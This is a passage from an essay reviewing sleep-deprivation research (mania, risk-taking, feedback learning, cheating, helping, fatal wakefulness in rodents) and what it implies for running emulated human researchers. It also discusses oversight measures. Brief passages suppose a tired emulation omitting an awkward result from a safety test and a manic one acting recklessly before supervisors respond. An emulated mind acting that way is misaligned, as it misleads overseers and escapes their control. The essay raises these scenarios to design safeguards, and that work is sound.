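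An emulation that could choose its own hours would risk the same vicious circle. If it became manic, it would feel rested and want to skip its next sleep period, and its operators would have a financial reason to agree. It could make a week's worth of reckless decisions while its supervisors were discussing what to do.

### Dopamine and adenosine

Dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement, motivation and reward, could help explain why sleep loss can both relieve depression and set off mania. In 2023 Mingzheng Wu and colleagues at Northwestern University reported that mice became hyperactive, aggressive and hypersexual after about half a day without sleep. The mice also gave up less easily in standard tests of antidepressants, and this effect lasted longer than the hyperactivity. When the team silenced dopamine input to the medial prefrontal cortex, the antidepressant-like effect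 disappeared.

The evidence in humans is less consistent. After 27 young adults went a night without sleep, their ventral striatum, a region that receives a lot of dopamine, responded more strongly when they won money. Their reward system seems to have become more excitable. But Nora Volkow and colleagues, who used brain scans to measure dopamine receptors directly, concluded in 2012 that a sleepless night reduces the number of available receptors in this region and does not increase dopamine release. Fewer available receptors might explain the loss of pleasure in healthy people, but they don't explain mania well.

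The other candidate is adenosine, a chemical that builds up during waking and makes people sleepy. In 2013 Dustin Hines and colleagues found that sleep deprivation had no antidepressant-like effect on mice that lacked a working version of one adenosine receptor. A drug that activated this receptor produced the effect without sleep loss. Adenosine would explain why patients relapse when they sleep, since its level falls during sleep, but it would not explain mania, because manic people do not feel sleepy.

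Both explanations depend heavily on experiments in which mice struggle longer when held by the tail or placed in water. This behavior is very different from a person's recovery from depression, and a mouse might struggle longer simply because it is hyperactive. The two explanations are compatible, and adenosine may contribute more to the relief and dopamine more to the mania.

An emulation that reproduced only the brain's wiring and fast electrical signals might not include either mechanism. It might then have no risk of mania, but it might also lack recognisably human moods. In a more detailed emulation, engineers could block the effects of adenosine to prevent sleepiness, while leaving any changes in dopamine in place. This would remove one of the feelings that normally send people to bed, but nobody knows whether it would make mania more likely.

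### Whom to emulate, and when to worry

If an emulation's job might involve lost sleep, operators could avoid choosing anyone who has bipolar disorder or a close relative with it, since the illness runs strongly in families. This precaution would exclude some excellent researchers. Operators who could guarantee regular sleep would have a weaker case for it, because regular sleep helps control the risk.

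Testing candidates with one sleepless night would not help much, because staying well afterwards is weak evidence that a candidate is not prone to mania. Nearly nine in ten of the Milan patients, all of whom had bipolar disorder, went through three such nights without mania or hypomania. A longer test would be more informative, but it could also bring on a first episode in someone who might otherwise never have had one.

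Milder reactions are also hard to predict. Palmer and colleagues mention an experiment in which short sleep did not worsen negative mood overall but did worsen it in people who naturally stay up late. Excluding such people because of one result would be unwise.

The selection process could even favour the wrong people. Sponsors would probably prefer candidates who are tireless, confident and proud of how little they sleep. Some of these candidates may really need less sleep than others, but some may be mildly hypomanic, and a brief interview might not show the difference.

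The same mistake is possible once the emulation is running. Healthy people lose vigour when they lose sleep, and this was the largest effect in the meta-analysis. So an emulation that says it feels superb after 30 subjective hours awake may be reacting as some people with bipolar disorder do. Its operators shouldn't take this as proof that it copes well, and they should be at least as worried as if it had complained of exhaustion.

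They could compare its behaviour with that of the same mind when rested: how fast it talks, how many projects it starts and abandons, and how sure it is of its conclusions. They could also agree on a sleep schedule with the emulation while it is rested, and refuse to renegotiate later. If it asks to skip a night because it feels too well to need sleep, it should go to sleep early. It may just be excited about a good idea, but a night's sleep would take very little clock time.

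## How does lost sleep change the taking of risks?

There is better evidence that lost sleep weakens the brain's response to losses than that it makes people want more risk. Experiments do not consistently find an increased desire for risk. In one experiment, people who had missed two nights' sleep also had great difficulty adapting when the rules of a task changed.

An emulated researcher that keeps putting effort into a doubtful line of work may have come to prefer long shots, may care less about what it could lose, or may have failed to take in the results that should have discouraged it. Its operators would see much the same behaviour in each case, but the remedies would differ. Psychologists use different tasks to try to distinguish these causes, though no task does so perfectly.

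### Pumping a balloon

The balloon analogue risk task measures appetite for risk. A player pumps up a balloon on a screen, and each pump adds money to a pot. The player can bank the pot at any time but loses it if the balloon bursts. If the computer picks the bursting point at random from 1 to N, a player who plans to make k pumps has a (N − k)/N chance of banking the money. At one dollar a pump, the average winnings per balloon are:

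k · (N − k)/N

Expected earnings are highest when k is half of N. Someone who usually stops well short of halfway would earn more by pumping more, so extra pumps show a greater appetite for risk but not necessarily worse judgment.

Results on this task are mixed. William Killgore and colleagues found that people took more risks after 75 hours awake. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Altered Postcentral Connectivity after Sleep Deprivation Correlates to Impaired Risk Perception*, reported that "risk perception" fell in 16 men after about 36 hours awake. They scored risk perception by how close players came to the bursting point before banking, so a lower score should mean more cautious play rather than recklessness.

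Ruiz-Herrera, Friedman and colleagues (2024), in *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, tried to separate the effect of time awake from that of time of day. They kept 13 adults awake for 39 hours in a constant routine. The participants stayed in bed in dim light and ate identical snacks every hour, so changes in light, meals and activity could not create a daily rhythm. Every two hours they played 30 rounds of a balloon-pumping game that measures risk-taking. They took the most risk 5.5 hours after waking and the least at 29.5 hours.

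Those two sessions were exactly 24 hours apart, so time of day cannot explain the difference between them. Lost sleep may not explain it either, because by the later session the participants had played about 600 balloons for imaginary money and may have been bored.

### Betting on dice

In the Game of Dice Task, players know the odds. Before each throw they bet on one number or on a group of up to four, and they win or lose a fixed sum.

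| Numbers in the bet | Chance of winning | Sum won or lost (yuan) | Average result per throw (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 1,000 | −667 |
| 2 | 2 in 6 | 500 | −167 |
| 3 | 3 in 6 | 200 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 in 6 | 100 | +33 |

In this task the safest bet is also the best one, so taking more risks means playing worse. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making*, gave the task to 37 male students seven times over 36 hours awake. Their choices were significantly worse at 20, 32 and 36 hours than at the start. Slower reactions on the vigilance test statistically accounted for part of the decline, so some of it may be due to inattention rather than a greater willingness to take risks.

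The team's more striking claim is that the students became worse at using negative feedback, meaning that they switched less often to a good bet after losing a bad one. This is weak evidence about sleep. The drop was already significant after eight hours awake, at about three in the afternoon, before anyone had lost any sleep. The study had no rested group for comparison, so repeating the task could have caused the drop. Players also learn nothing new from a lost throw, since the odds never change.

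### From avoiding losses to seeking gains

In *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses* (2007), Vinod Venkatraman and colleagues used fMRI to scan 26 young adults as they gambled after 24 hours awake. When they made a riskier choice, the right nucleus accumbens, a region involved in anticipating rewards, responded more strongly than after normal sleep. When they lost, the insula, which is involved in unpleasant feelings, responded less. The insula's response to losses was also weaker in 13 other people who only watched the results of a computer's choices, so the change did not depend on having made the decision.

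*Sleep deprivation biases the neural mechanisms underlying economic preferences* (2011) reports that sleep loss also changed people's choices. Each gamble had five possible outcomes, some gains and some losses, and participants could improve it before playing. For example, someone facing outcomes from a gain of $80 to a loss of $70 might have $15 to raise the top prize or reduce the worst loss. After a night without sleep, participants shifted from reducing losses towards raising gains. The size of this shift was unrelated to how much each person's vigilance had declined. If that holds for emulations, restoring an emulation's attention would not necessarily restore its caution.

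The experiment had only 29 volunteers, and time of day may have contributed to the results. According to Duke Health, the volunteers did the tasks at 8 a.m. after sleeping but at 6 a.m. after staying awake.

The shift towards gains is different from a drop in loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, though the two are easy to confuse. The average person weighs losses about twice as heavily, and so would refuse an even chance of winning $15 or losing $10. Venkatraman's team tested for a change in loss aversion and did not find one.

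*Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* (Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu, 2015) reports an experiment in which 29 people made hundreds of choices between a certain sum and a gamble. The researchers calculated how good a gamble had to be before each person would take it, and a sleepless night did not change this for gains or for losses. But when choosing between possible gains, sleep-deprived people relied less on a gamble's average value, which takes some arithmetic, and more on the probability of winning, which was shown on the screen. A 25% chance of $60 is worth three times as much on average as a certain $5, but someone who looks mainly at the 25% may turn it down. A tired mind could therefore make worse choices even if its appetite for risk stayed the same.

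In a later study of 56 adults, described in Neuroscience News' *Sleep Loss Impairs Decision-Making*, one lost night weakened the brain's response to both wins and losses. The 2007 experiment also found a weaker response to losses, but its result for wins was different. In the later study, the lost night did not change how much risk people took on a version of the balloon task.

### When the rules change

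Exhausted people make terrible decisions in real emergencies, yet lost sleep had long seemed to have only small effects on decision-making in the laboratory. Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* describes how Paul Whitney and colleagues tried to resolve this discrepancy. In an emergency, people have to keep learning from the results of what they do, which many laboratory tasks do not require.

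*Feedback Blunting* (2015) used a reversal task. Participants learned by trial and error which items to respond to and which to ignore. The researchers then swapped the two sets without warning, so every learned response was now wrong, and participants could discover this only from the feedback. The team randomly assigned 13 people to stay awake for 62 hours and 13 to sleep normally.

The sleepless group had trouble learning the original rule and far more trouble adapting to the new one. Lapses of attention could not explain this, and sleep loss did not significantly affect their performance on a working-memory test. Skin conducts electricity slightly better when a person is emotionally aroused, and theirs reacted less to feedback, which suggests that being right or wrong affected them less. The team offers two explanations. Participants may have noticed their errors without feeling bad enough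 to change their behaviour, or they may have failed to connect the errors with the choices that caused them.

In *Sleep Deprivation Diminishes Attentional Control Effectiveness and Impairs Flexible Adaptation*, Whitney, Hinson and colleagues (2017) again found that sleep-deprived people could keep information in mind but adapted poorly when conditions changed. Rats that have lost sleep also do badly when the correct image is switched, although *Image discrimination reversal learning is impaired by sleep deprivation in rats* leaves open whether they become rigid or merely tired.

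Shorter sleep seems to do much less damage. Gerhardsson, Porada and colleagues (2020), in *Does insufficient sleep affect how you learn from reward or punishment?*, tested 32 people after two normal nights and after two nights of four hours. The participants saw pairs of unfamiliar symbols and learned which one in each pair won more often. The team modelled this learning with a standard equation:

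new value = old value + α · (result − old value)

The result is 1 for "correct" and 0 for "wrong", and α is the learning rate. If a symbol's value starts at 0.5, one "wrong" lowers it to 0.4 when α is 0.2, but only to 0.45 when α is 0.1. After the short nights, people had a lower learning rate for negative feedback over the whole task. But in the first round they were no less likely to switch after a wrong answer, and in a final test they used what they had learned equally well. The winning symbols also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment did not test the kind of adaptation that failed after 62 hours awake.

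Results on mental flexibility in general are mixed. *The effects of sleep deprivation on cognitive flexibility*, a review of 17 studies, counts eight that found impairment, six that found no decline and two that found an improvement.

### Why the results conflict

*Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) is the broadest recent survey. Of the 25 studies it reviews, sixteen found worse decisions after sleep loss and six found no significant effect.

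This count of studies doesn't show how large the effect is, and the studies differ greatly in quality. One analyzes the captain's errors before the airship *Italia* crashed. Another asked 371 sports officials to rate their own decisions. The review counts the constant-routine study as the only one in which sleep loss improved decisions, because the participants took fewer risks. On the balloon task, however, taking fewer risks can mean earning less money.

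Most of the studies had fewer than 75 participants, so chance could explain some of the disagreement. With 13 people, Ruiz-Herrera and colleagues failed to repeat an earlier finding that people pump balloons differently in the morning and the afternoon, and calculated that they would have needed 40 to detect it reliably. Time of day may still matter. In *Winning and Losing*, people took more risks after a week of short sleep, and also when they made choices at a time of day that didn't suit them, but the two effects were not additive.

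Men and women may also react differently to sleep loss. Ferrara, Bottasso and colleagues (2015), in *Gender Differences in Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risk and Inequality Aversion*, gave 16 men and 16 women a series of choices between lotteries with prizes of up to €15. After a sleepless night, the men chose riskier lotteries and the women chose safer ones. An Australian experiment with 47 people also found that women became more cautious about possible gains after sleep loss, while men took more risks to avoid losses after a whole night awake. If this pattern is real, experiments that recruit only men, such as the dice study, will exaggerate how reckless sleep loss makes people in general.

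Ferrara's team also asked participants to divide money between themselves and a stranger. They concluded that sleep loss made women less averse to unequal outcomes and more selfish. But their estimate for the share that women kept is weak evidence for the opposite, so this result needs repeating. The study included 16 people of each sex, too few to use any of these findings to predict how a particular man's or woman's emulation would behave.

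The kind of sleep loss also seems to matter. In 2017 Angelina Maric and colleagues reported that people took more financial risks after a week of short nights but not after a single night without sleep. They did not notice the change, just as people on short sleep often fail to notice their declining attention. The increase was related to weaker slow-wave sleep over the right prefrontal cortex, a region involved in restraining risky behaviour. An Italian team later found a similar pattern in two separate groups. One lost night had no significant effect on risk-taking in 32 people, but five short nights made 42 others more impulsive and more willing to take risks.

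Neither result is conclusive, but halving an emulation's sleep for a week could change its willingness to take risks more than depriving it of sleep for one night.

### The most dangerous change for an emulation

For a mind making consequential decisions, failing to learn from bad results is probably the most dangerous of these changes. Operators can limit an appetite for risk from outside, for example by capping the emulation's spending or requiring approval for anything irreversible. It is much harder to protect against an emulated researcher who does not react to evidence that a plan is failing, because most of a researcher's work involves reacting to such evidence.

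There is moderately good evidence for this effect after two nights awake. The main experiment was randomised and found a large impairment, but it had only 26 participants. The evidence for the effect after nights of short sleep is weak, and nobody has run the reversal task on people who have slept badly for months. At a speed factor of 1,000, an emulation would reach 62 hours awake in under four minutes of real time.

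Vigilance tests alone would not detect the problem, since lapses of attention did not explain it. Operators could add a task whose rules reverse without warning and compare the emulation's score with that of a copy started from a rested snapshot. They would have to vary the task, because an emulation that remembered earlier tests would learn to expect the reversal.

Engineers might also cause the problem by altering an emulation to spare it some distress during long hours. If people learn from mistakes partly because mistakes feel bad, the altered emulation might learn less from its errors. *Feedback Blunting* does not settle whether the weaker feeling causes the poorer learning, so engineers would need to test any such change on a rested emulation before relying on it in a tired one.

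## Does lost sleep make people less moral, honest or helpful?

People who lose sleep seem to cheat somewhat more and to be less willing to help, but there is little evidence that they change their minds about what is right. This matters because the case for emulated researchers depends on their keeping human values. If tiredness only made an emulation behave worse, rest would probably solve the problem, but an emulation whose values had changed might see nothing wrong with what it was doing.

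### Slower answers to hard dilemmas

In *The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), William Killgore's team at Walter Reed gave 26 healthy adults a set of dilemmas, some emotionally charged and some not, and asked whether particular actions were appropriate. The participants answered once when rested and again after 53 hours awake. In a standard pair of examples, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to save them is to push a man off a bridge into its path or, in the milder version, to pull a lever that diverts it towards one person. Most people find pushing the man much harder to accept, though both actions sacrifice one person to save five.

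Sleep loss significantly slowed answers only to the emotionally charged dilemmas. General sluggishness would probably have slowed answers to the others too, so the team concluded that tired people have trouble combining emotion with reasoning. Sleep loss also affected some participants' willingness to accept solutions that violated their moral beliefs, though people who scored high on a test of emotional intelligence changed less.

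In *Sleep deprivation affects moral judgment*, a press release from the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, Killgore said the findings about slowness do not suggest a decline in "morality" or in the quality of moral beliefs.

### From principles to rules

*The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers* (Olsen, Pallesen and Eid, 2010) found a larger change. The study tested 71 Norwegian officer cadets when rested and during exercises in which they slept about two and a half hours a night for five nights. The short nights severely impaired the cadets' principled reasoning and made them rely much more on rules. Reasoning based on self-interest did not change overall.

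Researchers measure this kind of reasoning with the Defining Issues Test, which presents five dilemmas. For each one, participants rate 12 considerations by importance and rank the top four. Some considerations appeal to universal principles of justice, some to laws and social order, and some to personal gain. A few are meaningless, to catch people who pick whatever sounds impressive. A first choice earns four points, a second choice three, and so on, which makes 50 points over the five dilemmas. The main result is the P-score:

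P = 100 × (points given to principled considerations) / 50

The P-score measures which arguments people think are important, not what they decide or would do. It also assumes that reasoning from principles is more mature than reasoning from rules. Somebody who rejects that assumption could say the cadets became more conventional without becoming less moral.

The 24 cadets who scored highest when rested had the largest drop in scores, and they became more self-interested as well as more rule-bound. The 23 who scored lowest did not change. Part of this pattern is probably a statistical artefact, because people selected for a very high score on one occasion tend to score lower on another. If some of it is real, it is a problem for emulation, because sponsors would presumably want to emulate people who reason well about right and wrong, and their reasoning may suffer most from sleep loss.

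Sunde, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work*, found a smaller effect in 30 young adults who worked simulated night shifts and slept at home. At half past three on the second night, their average P-score was 46, compared with 51 by day. The difference is less than three of the 50 ranking points, or less than one first-place ranking. The score for rule-based reasoning rose from 23 to 27, and the score for self-interest hardly changed. The daytime test always came last, when most participants had already seen the dilemmas twice, so practice may explain part of the gap.

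*Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices in moral dilemmas* (Cellini, Lotto and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a nap changes moral choices. Sixty people responded to moral dilemmas at nine in the morning and again at five in the afternoon. Forty of them napped at noon, and 17 of those reached REM sleep. Choices in trolley-style dilemmas did not differ between the groups or between morning and afternoon.

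The paper's title somewhat overstates the emotional effect, since average feelings did not clearly differ between the groups either. The claim depends on a correlation among the 17 people who had REM sleep. Those with stronger theta waves during REM found some of the afternoon decisions more unpleasant than the morning ones, although the team had predicted that REM sleep would make them less unpleasant. In everyday situations, such as a chance to lie or steal, people were more willing to break moral rules in the afternoon whether or not they had napped.

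### Who cheats when tired?

People can give a noble answer to a hypothetical trolley problem without having to act on it. Studies of honesty are better evidence of how people behave, though the early ones could not show that sleep loss caused dishonesty.

*Lack of sleep and unethical conduct* (Barnes, Schaubroeck and colleagues, 2011) found that people who slept less had less self-control and behaved less ethically in laboratory tasks. At various workplaces, supervisors also reported more unethical behaviour from employees who slept little or badly. A further study followed the same people over time and found similar effects. This result is the most useful because lasting differences between short and long sleepers cannot explain it. But the team did not control how much people slept, so a stressful week, for example, could have caused both the bad nights and the bad behaviour.

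In *Examining the effects of sleep deprivation on workplace deviance* (2011), Michael Christian and Aleksander Ellis studied 171 nurses and then ran an experiment with 75 students. The Association for Psychological Science's *Sleep Deprivation Linked To Inappropriate, Unethical Behavior on the Job* describes both. Nurses who had slept less than six hours were more likely to admit to behavior such as making hurtful comments or deliberately working slowly. The experiment compared students who stayed awake for 24 hours with others who slept normally, and its results largely agreed with the nurse study. Christian and Ellis propose that sleep loss has these effects by weakening self-control and increasing hostility. The increased hostility may partly reflect poorer control of emotion.

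The best evidence on cheating comes from *Unethical decision making and sleep restriction* (Dickinson and Masclet, 2023), which randomly assigned more than 200 people to try to sleep either five to six hours or eight to nine hours a night for a week at home, and checked their sleep with wrist monitors. Participants then had two chances to cheat for money. In one task they reported their own coin flips, so the researchers could detect cheating only from the group's average results. In the other they reported how many number puzzles they had solved, which the researchers could check. The short sleepers cheated significantly more in both. In a third task, participants could pay to destroy another participant's money, and the short sleepers were no more destructive than the others.

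*Nighttime Ethics* (Dickinson, 2026) compared the choices 105 people made from 3 to 5 p.m. with those they made from 3 to 5 a.m. They rated their sleepiness at 7.4 on a nine-point scale at night and 4.0 by day. In one task they rolled a die in private and claimed up to $5 for the result. In another they reported ten coin flips, and every dollar they claimed came out of another participant's payment. They also faced trolley dilemmas in which other participants' real earnings were at stake instead of lives.

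| Task | Reason for tiredness | Who loses | Change when tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting coin flips | A week of short nights | The researchers | More cheating |
| Reporting solved puzzles | A week of short nights | The researchers | More cheating |
| Paying to destroy money | A week of short nights | Another participant | Not significant |
| Reporting a die roll | Time of night | The researchers | More claims of the top prize |
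| Reporting coin flips | Time of night | Another participant | Not significant |
| Trolley dilemmas with real earnings | Time of night | Other participants | Not significant |

Tired people apparently cheat when the money comes from a research budget, but not when it comes from another participant. Dickinson and Masclet link this to a 2019 meta-analysis by Nils Köbis and colleagues, which found that acting on impulse makes people less honest when the victim is abstract.

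The evidence for this idea is thin. Participants gained no money by destroying someone else's or by diverting an imaginary trolley, so those tasks test for spite or bad judgment more than for greed. Only the second coin-flip task combined a temptation with a real victim, and there people claimed fewer heads on average at night (5.3) than by day (5.6). Honest reports would average 5. The die-roll result is also weak, since claims of the top prize became more common at night but the average claim did not rise significantly. People awake at four in the morning are also not necessarily short of sleep, so a difference between night and day may not be due to sleep loss.

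If the pattern is real, an emulated researcher would often be in the more dangerous situation. If it is tired and tempted to leave an awkward result out of a safety test, the people who could suffer are strangers it will never meet. Even its own supervisors would seem very slow to reply, so almost everyone outside the computer might come to seem abstract to it.

### Less willing to help

*Sleep loss leads to the withdrawal of human helping* (Ben Simon, Vallat and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies. In the first, 24 healthy adults filled in a questionnaire about helping people, once after a night's sleep and once after a night awake. The average score fell from 3.88 to 3.59 after the night awake, and 78% of participants became less willing to help. This applied to helping friends and colleagues as well as strangers. Changes in mood or in willingness to make an effort did not explain the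 drop.

The participants also did a task in an fMRI scanner that involved working out what other people are like. After the sleepless night, they had less activity in the social cognition network, a group of brain regions people use to think about other minds. Those whose activity dropped most also tended to lose the most willingness to help, but with 23 people this correlation only just reached significance.

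For four days, 136 people in the second study kept sleep diaries and answered questions about helping. They were less willing to help after nights when they spent more of their time in bed awake. The number of hours they slept made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the claim that lost sleep itself makes people less helpful.

Both of those studies measured what people said they would do. The third study analysed more than three million real donations made between 2001 and 2016 through DonorsChoose, an American website that raises money for schools. In the week after the clocks went forward in spring, which shortens one night by an hour, the amounts donated were about 10% lower than in the surrounding weeks. The team found no significant drop when the clocks went back in autumn, or in Arizona and Hawaii, which do not change their clocks.

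These comparisons are sensible but less decisive than they seem. The estimate for Arizona and Hawaii is imprecise, and the gap between it and the estimate for the other states is only about one and a half times the gap's standard error, so chance could easily explain the difference. The study also did not measure donors' sleep. Changing the clocks disrupts routines in other ways, and lighter evenings might keep some people away from their computers.

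Experiments in which people can share real money give mixed results. Clark and Dickinson (2020), in *The effect of sleep on public good contributions and punishment*, had 126 students sleep either five to six or eight to nine hours a night for a week, then play a game in groups of three. Each player had 15 tokens per round and earned 8 cents, in the game's currency, for each token they kept. Each token a player contributed earned all three players 5 cents each. Players earned $1.20 each if everyone kept their tokens and $2.25 each if everyone contributed them, but a player who kept everything while the other two contributed everything would earn $2.70.

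When players could not punish each other, short sleepers contributed as much as well-rested players. When players could pay to punish each other, short sleepers contributed more. They probably did not become more generous, since they gave more only when they could be punished. The groups also stayed together for ten rounds, so a selfish player could have contributed early on just to encourage the others to contribute.

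In other games, tired people looked more guarded. In *Bargaining and trust*, people who had been awake for 36 hours were less likely to trust a partner fully with their money. They were also more likely to reject an unfair offer, even though rejecting it cost them money too, so greed alone doesn't explain this. In Dickinson and McElroy's *Sleep Restriction and time-of-day impacts on simple social interaction*, a week of moderately short nights made people greedier, less trusting and less trustworthy. It is unclear why this experiment found less cooperation when the public-goods game did not, but people may have less reason to protect their reputation in two-player games.

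Studler, Gianotti and colleagues (2024), in *Human Prosocial Preferences Are Related to Slow-Wave Activity in Sleep*, looked for a link between sleep and generosity in people who were sleeping normally. Fifty-four adults played a similar game once, and the team scored each person's generosity as their contribution minus what they expected the others to contribute. More generous people had relatively more slow-wave activity over the right temporoparietal junction, part of the social cognition network (r = 0.49). How long they slept did not explain this.

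The participants played the game before the night the team recorded their sleep, so that night's sleep could not have made them generous. The pattern of slow waves across a person's scalp is a stable trait, and it may just reflect how their brain is built. So the result does not show that an engineer could make an emulation kinder by giving it deeper sleep.

### Weaker self-control or weaker attention to others?

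Some researchers think tired people still notice what others need but cannot resist temptation, because lost sleep weakens the prefrontal cortex and with it self-control. Others, including Ben Simon and colleagues, think tired people pay less attention to others' thoughts and needs.

The self-control account fits the cheating experiments better, because a participant can lie about a coin flip without misunderstanding anyone. If inattention to others were the main problem, lost sleep should increase cheating at least as much when another participant bears the loss, and so far it has not. But Barnes's team based its account on ego depletion, the idea that self-control uses up a limited resource, which has replicated poorly. In 2016, 23 laboratories repeated a standard ego-depletion experiment and found an effect close to zero. Lost sleep could still weaken self-control in some other way.

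The attention account better explains the findings on helping. Saying on a questionnaire that you would help a friend takes little self-control, yet sleep loss reduced people's willingness to help, and activity in the social cognition network fell with it. Sunde and colleagues also cite evidence that short sleep makes people less likely to notice that a situation raises a moral question.

Lost sleep may well make people both less empathetic and more impulsive. *Predicting and mitigating fatigue effects due to sleep deprivation*, a review, describes an experiment in which both changes appeared after two nights awake. The two problems would need different precautions in an emulation. Tighter controls might stop a tired emulation from giving in to temptation, but they would be less useful if it failed to notice that its work could hurt someone.

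### Changed values or worse conduct?

None of these studies clearly shows that lost sleep changes people's values. Most measured conduct, or how people answered on a single occasion, and tired people can act against values they still hold. Only one of the 25 studies in the review by Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues looked at ethical decisions, and it measured cheating.

Several results suggest that people keep their values when they lose sleep. The short sleepers who cheated more did not become more spiteful, and tired people remained sensitive to unfairness. Science Trends' *How To Reverse The Unethical Consequences Of Sleep Deprivation*, the psychologist David Welsh's summary of his team's experiments, reports that motivation and effort also affect how ethically sleep-deprived people behave. If so, they may be able to behave better when given a good enough reason. Similarly, in the gambling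 experiment, a sleepless night changed how people chose but not how much they disliked risk or loss.

The cadets are the best evidence on the other side, because ranking what matters in a dilemma is fairly close to stating one's values. But they moved towards rules and, on average, no closer to self-interest. An exhausted cadet may have chosen familiar rules because they were easier to think about than principled arguments, which are more abstract. A tired emulation with the same tendency might be quite reliable where its instructions were clear, and least reliable in new situations that no rule covered.

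The evidence favours the view that short periods of sleep loss worsen people's conduct but leave their values intact. No experiment kept people short of sleep for more than about a week, and the researchers did not ask people, after they had caught up on sleep, whether they stood by what they had done when tired.

Operators could test whether sleep loss had changed an emulation's values or only affected its decisions temporarily. They could start a copy from a snapshot taken when the emulation was rested, show it the tired emulation's decisions without saying who made them, and ask which ones it rejected. They could then let the tired emulation sleep and ask it the same question. If it now agreed with the rested copy, the problem was probably temporary. If it still defended its decisions, its values might have changed, but it might also have learned something the copy did not know, or be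 making excuses, which rested people often do too.

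## What happens when wakefulness lasts for weeks?

Rats that cannot sleep die within weeks, and mice can die within days. According to much of the evidence, these deaths start in the gut or the immune system, which an emulation might not have. People who stay awake for several days begin to hallucinate and can then become deluded, and an emulated brain might well do the same.

### Rats above water

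In the 1980s, Allan Rechtschaffen's laboratory at the University of Chicago built a device that could keep rats awake for weeks with only gentle stimulation. Two rats lived on a disk above shallow water, separated by a wall, while electrodes recorded their brain waves. Whenever the rat being deprived of sleep began to doze off, the disk slowly turned, and both rats had to walk to avoid being carried into the water.

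The other rat, the "yoked control", also had to walk whenever the disk turned. But the disk stayed still while the deprived rat was awake of its own accord, so the control could sleep then. The control lost some sleep, while the deprived rat lost nearly all of its sleep.

In 1989 Carol Everson, Bernard Bergmann and Rechtschaffen reported on ten sleep-deprived rats. After 11 to 32 days, all ten had died or come so close to death that the researchers killed them. The rats had eaten more than usual but lost weight, and had developed sores on their tails and paws. The controls stayed healthy. The researchers found no anatomical cause of death. *Not All Sleep Loss Is Equal* (2026), a review of methods for keeping rodents awake, adds that body temperature first rose and later fell.

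The rats' brains looked surprisingly normal. According to *Neural Consequences of Chronic Short Sleep* (2017), researchers examined sections from throughout the brain and found no increase in dying cells. Even rats near death could apparently recover completely with two weeks of undisturbed sleep, but others were past recovery and died even though the experiment had stopped.

### Did stress or infection kill them?

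The stress of constant disturbance, rather than sleep loss, could have made the rats ill. The Chicago team addressed this objection mainly with yoked controls. In *Sleep deprivation in the rat by the disk-over-water method* (1995), Rechtschaffen and Bergmann report little or no illness in the control rats, which had the same housing and forced walks as the sleep-deprived rats.

This is a good but incomplete answer. The disk always turned just as the deprived rat was dropping off, which may be more stressful than the same amount of walking at random moments. A control rat cannot share that experience without losing its own sleep. Panchin and Kovalzon (2021) point out in *Total Wake* that the same method did not kill pigeons, so what happened to the rats may not apply to every animal.

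The other suspected cause was infection. Researchers had found bacteria in the blood of dying rats but not of controls, and some concluded that blood poisoning caused the deaths and perhaps the earlier symptoms. Bergmann, Gilliland and colleagues (1996), in *Are physiological effects of sleep deprivation in the rat mediated by bacterial invasion?*, tested this by giving sleep-deprived rats antibiotics. The drugs controlled the bacteria, but the rats declined in much the same way. Infection probably killed some of the rats without causing their decline.

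### Damage to the gut

In 2020 Alexandra Vaccaro and colleagues at Harvard Medical School proposed a more specific cause of death, the buildup in the gut of reactive oxygen species, which are unstable molecules that damage cells. They kept fruit flies awake by switching on neurons that promote wakefulness. The sleepless flies had all died by about day 20, while flies that could sleep lived for up to about 40 days. The molecules accumulated in the sleepless flies' guts before they died. When the team fed the flies antioxidants, or made their guts produce more of the enzymes that remove these molecules, the flies lived about as long as normal, though they slept no more than before. Producing the enzymes in the nervous system did not save them.

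The team also found oxidative damage in the guts of mice after five days of sleep loss, but did not show that preventing it would keep mice alive.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Role of d-serine in intestinal ROS accumulation after sleep deprivation*, support the gut explanation and add a step involving d-serine, an amino acid that both the gut and the brain use as a signal. Flies with less of the enzyme that makes d-serine lost as much sleep as other flies but lived longer. In flies with no working enzyme, restoring it in the gut brought the oxidative damage back, while restoring it in the brain did not. Flies that were shaken for the same total time but had 12 hours a day to recover showed no significant ROS build-up, which makes it less likely that the shaking itself did the harm.

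However, not every sleepless fly dies early. Panchin and Kovalzon describe a study of 1,366 ordinary flies in which three females slept an average of only 15, 14 and 4 minutes a day. The same researchers used an automated device to deprive other flies of almost all sleep for life, which had no considerable effect on their survival. The method of keeping a fly awake may therefore matter as much as the lost sleep.

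### An immune reaction that starts in the brain

Sleep loss may kill mice by triggering a harmful immune response. *Prolonged sleep deprivation induces a cytokine-storm-like syndrome in mammals* (2023), by Di Sang and colleagues, describes a method that used water to keep mice awake 96% of the time. After four days, the mice had severe inflammation and about 80% of them died.

Sleep loss raised the level of prostaglandin D2, a signalling molecule, in the brains of mice. A transporter protein moved more of it into the blood, where it set off a reaction resembling a cytokine storm, in which the immune system floods the body with inflammatory signals. Blocking the molecule's effects greatly reduced the inflammation. *Not All Sleep Loss Is Equal* notes that mice with deficient immune systems resisted death, as this explanation predicts.

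The gut damage may begin in the brain too. Live Science's *Sleep deprivation harms the gut via the vagus nerve, early study reveals* reports that mice had about half the normal number of intestinal stem cells after two days without sleep. The researchers traced the damage to signals the brain sends to the gut through the vagus nerve. An emulated brain might send the same signals, but they would have nothing to damage if it had no gut or immune system.

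### A point of no return

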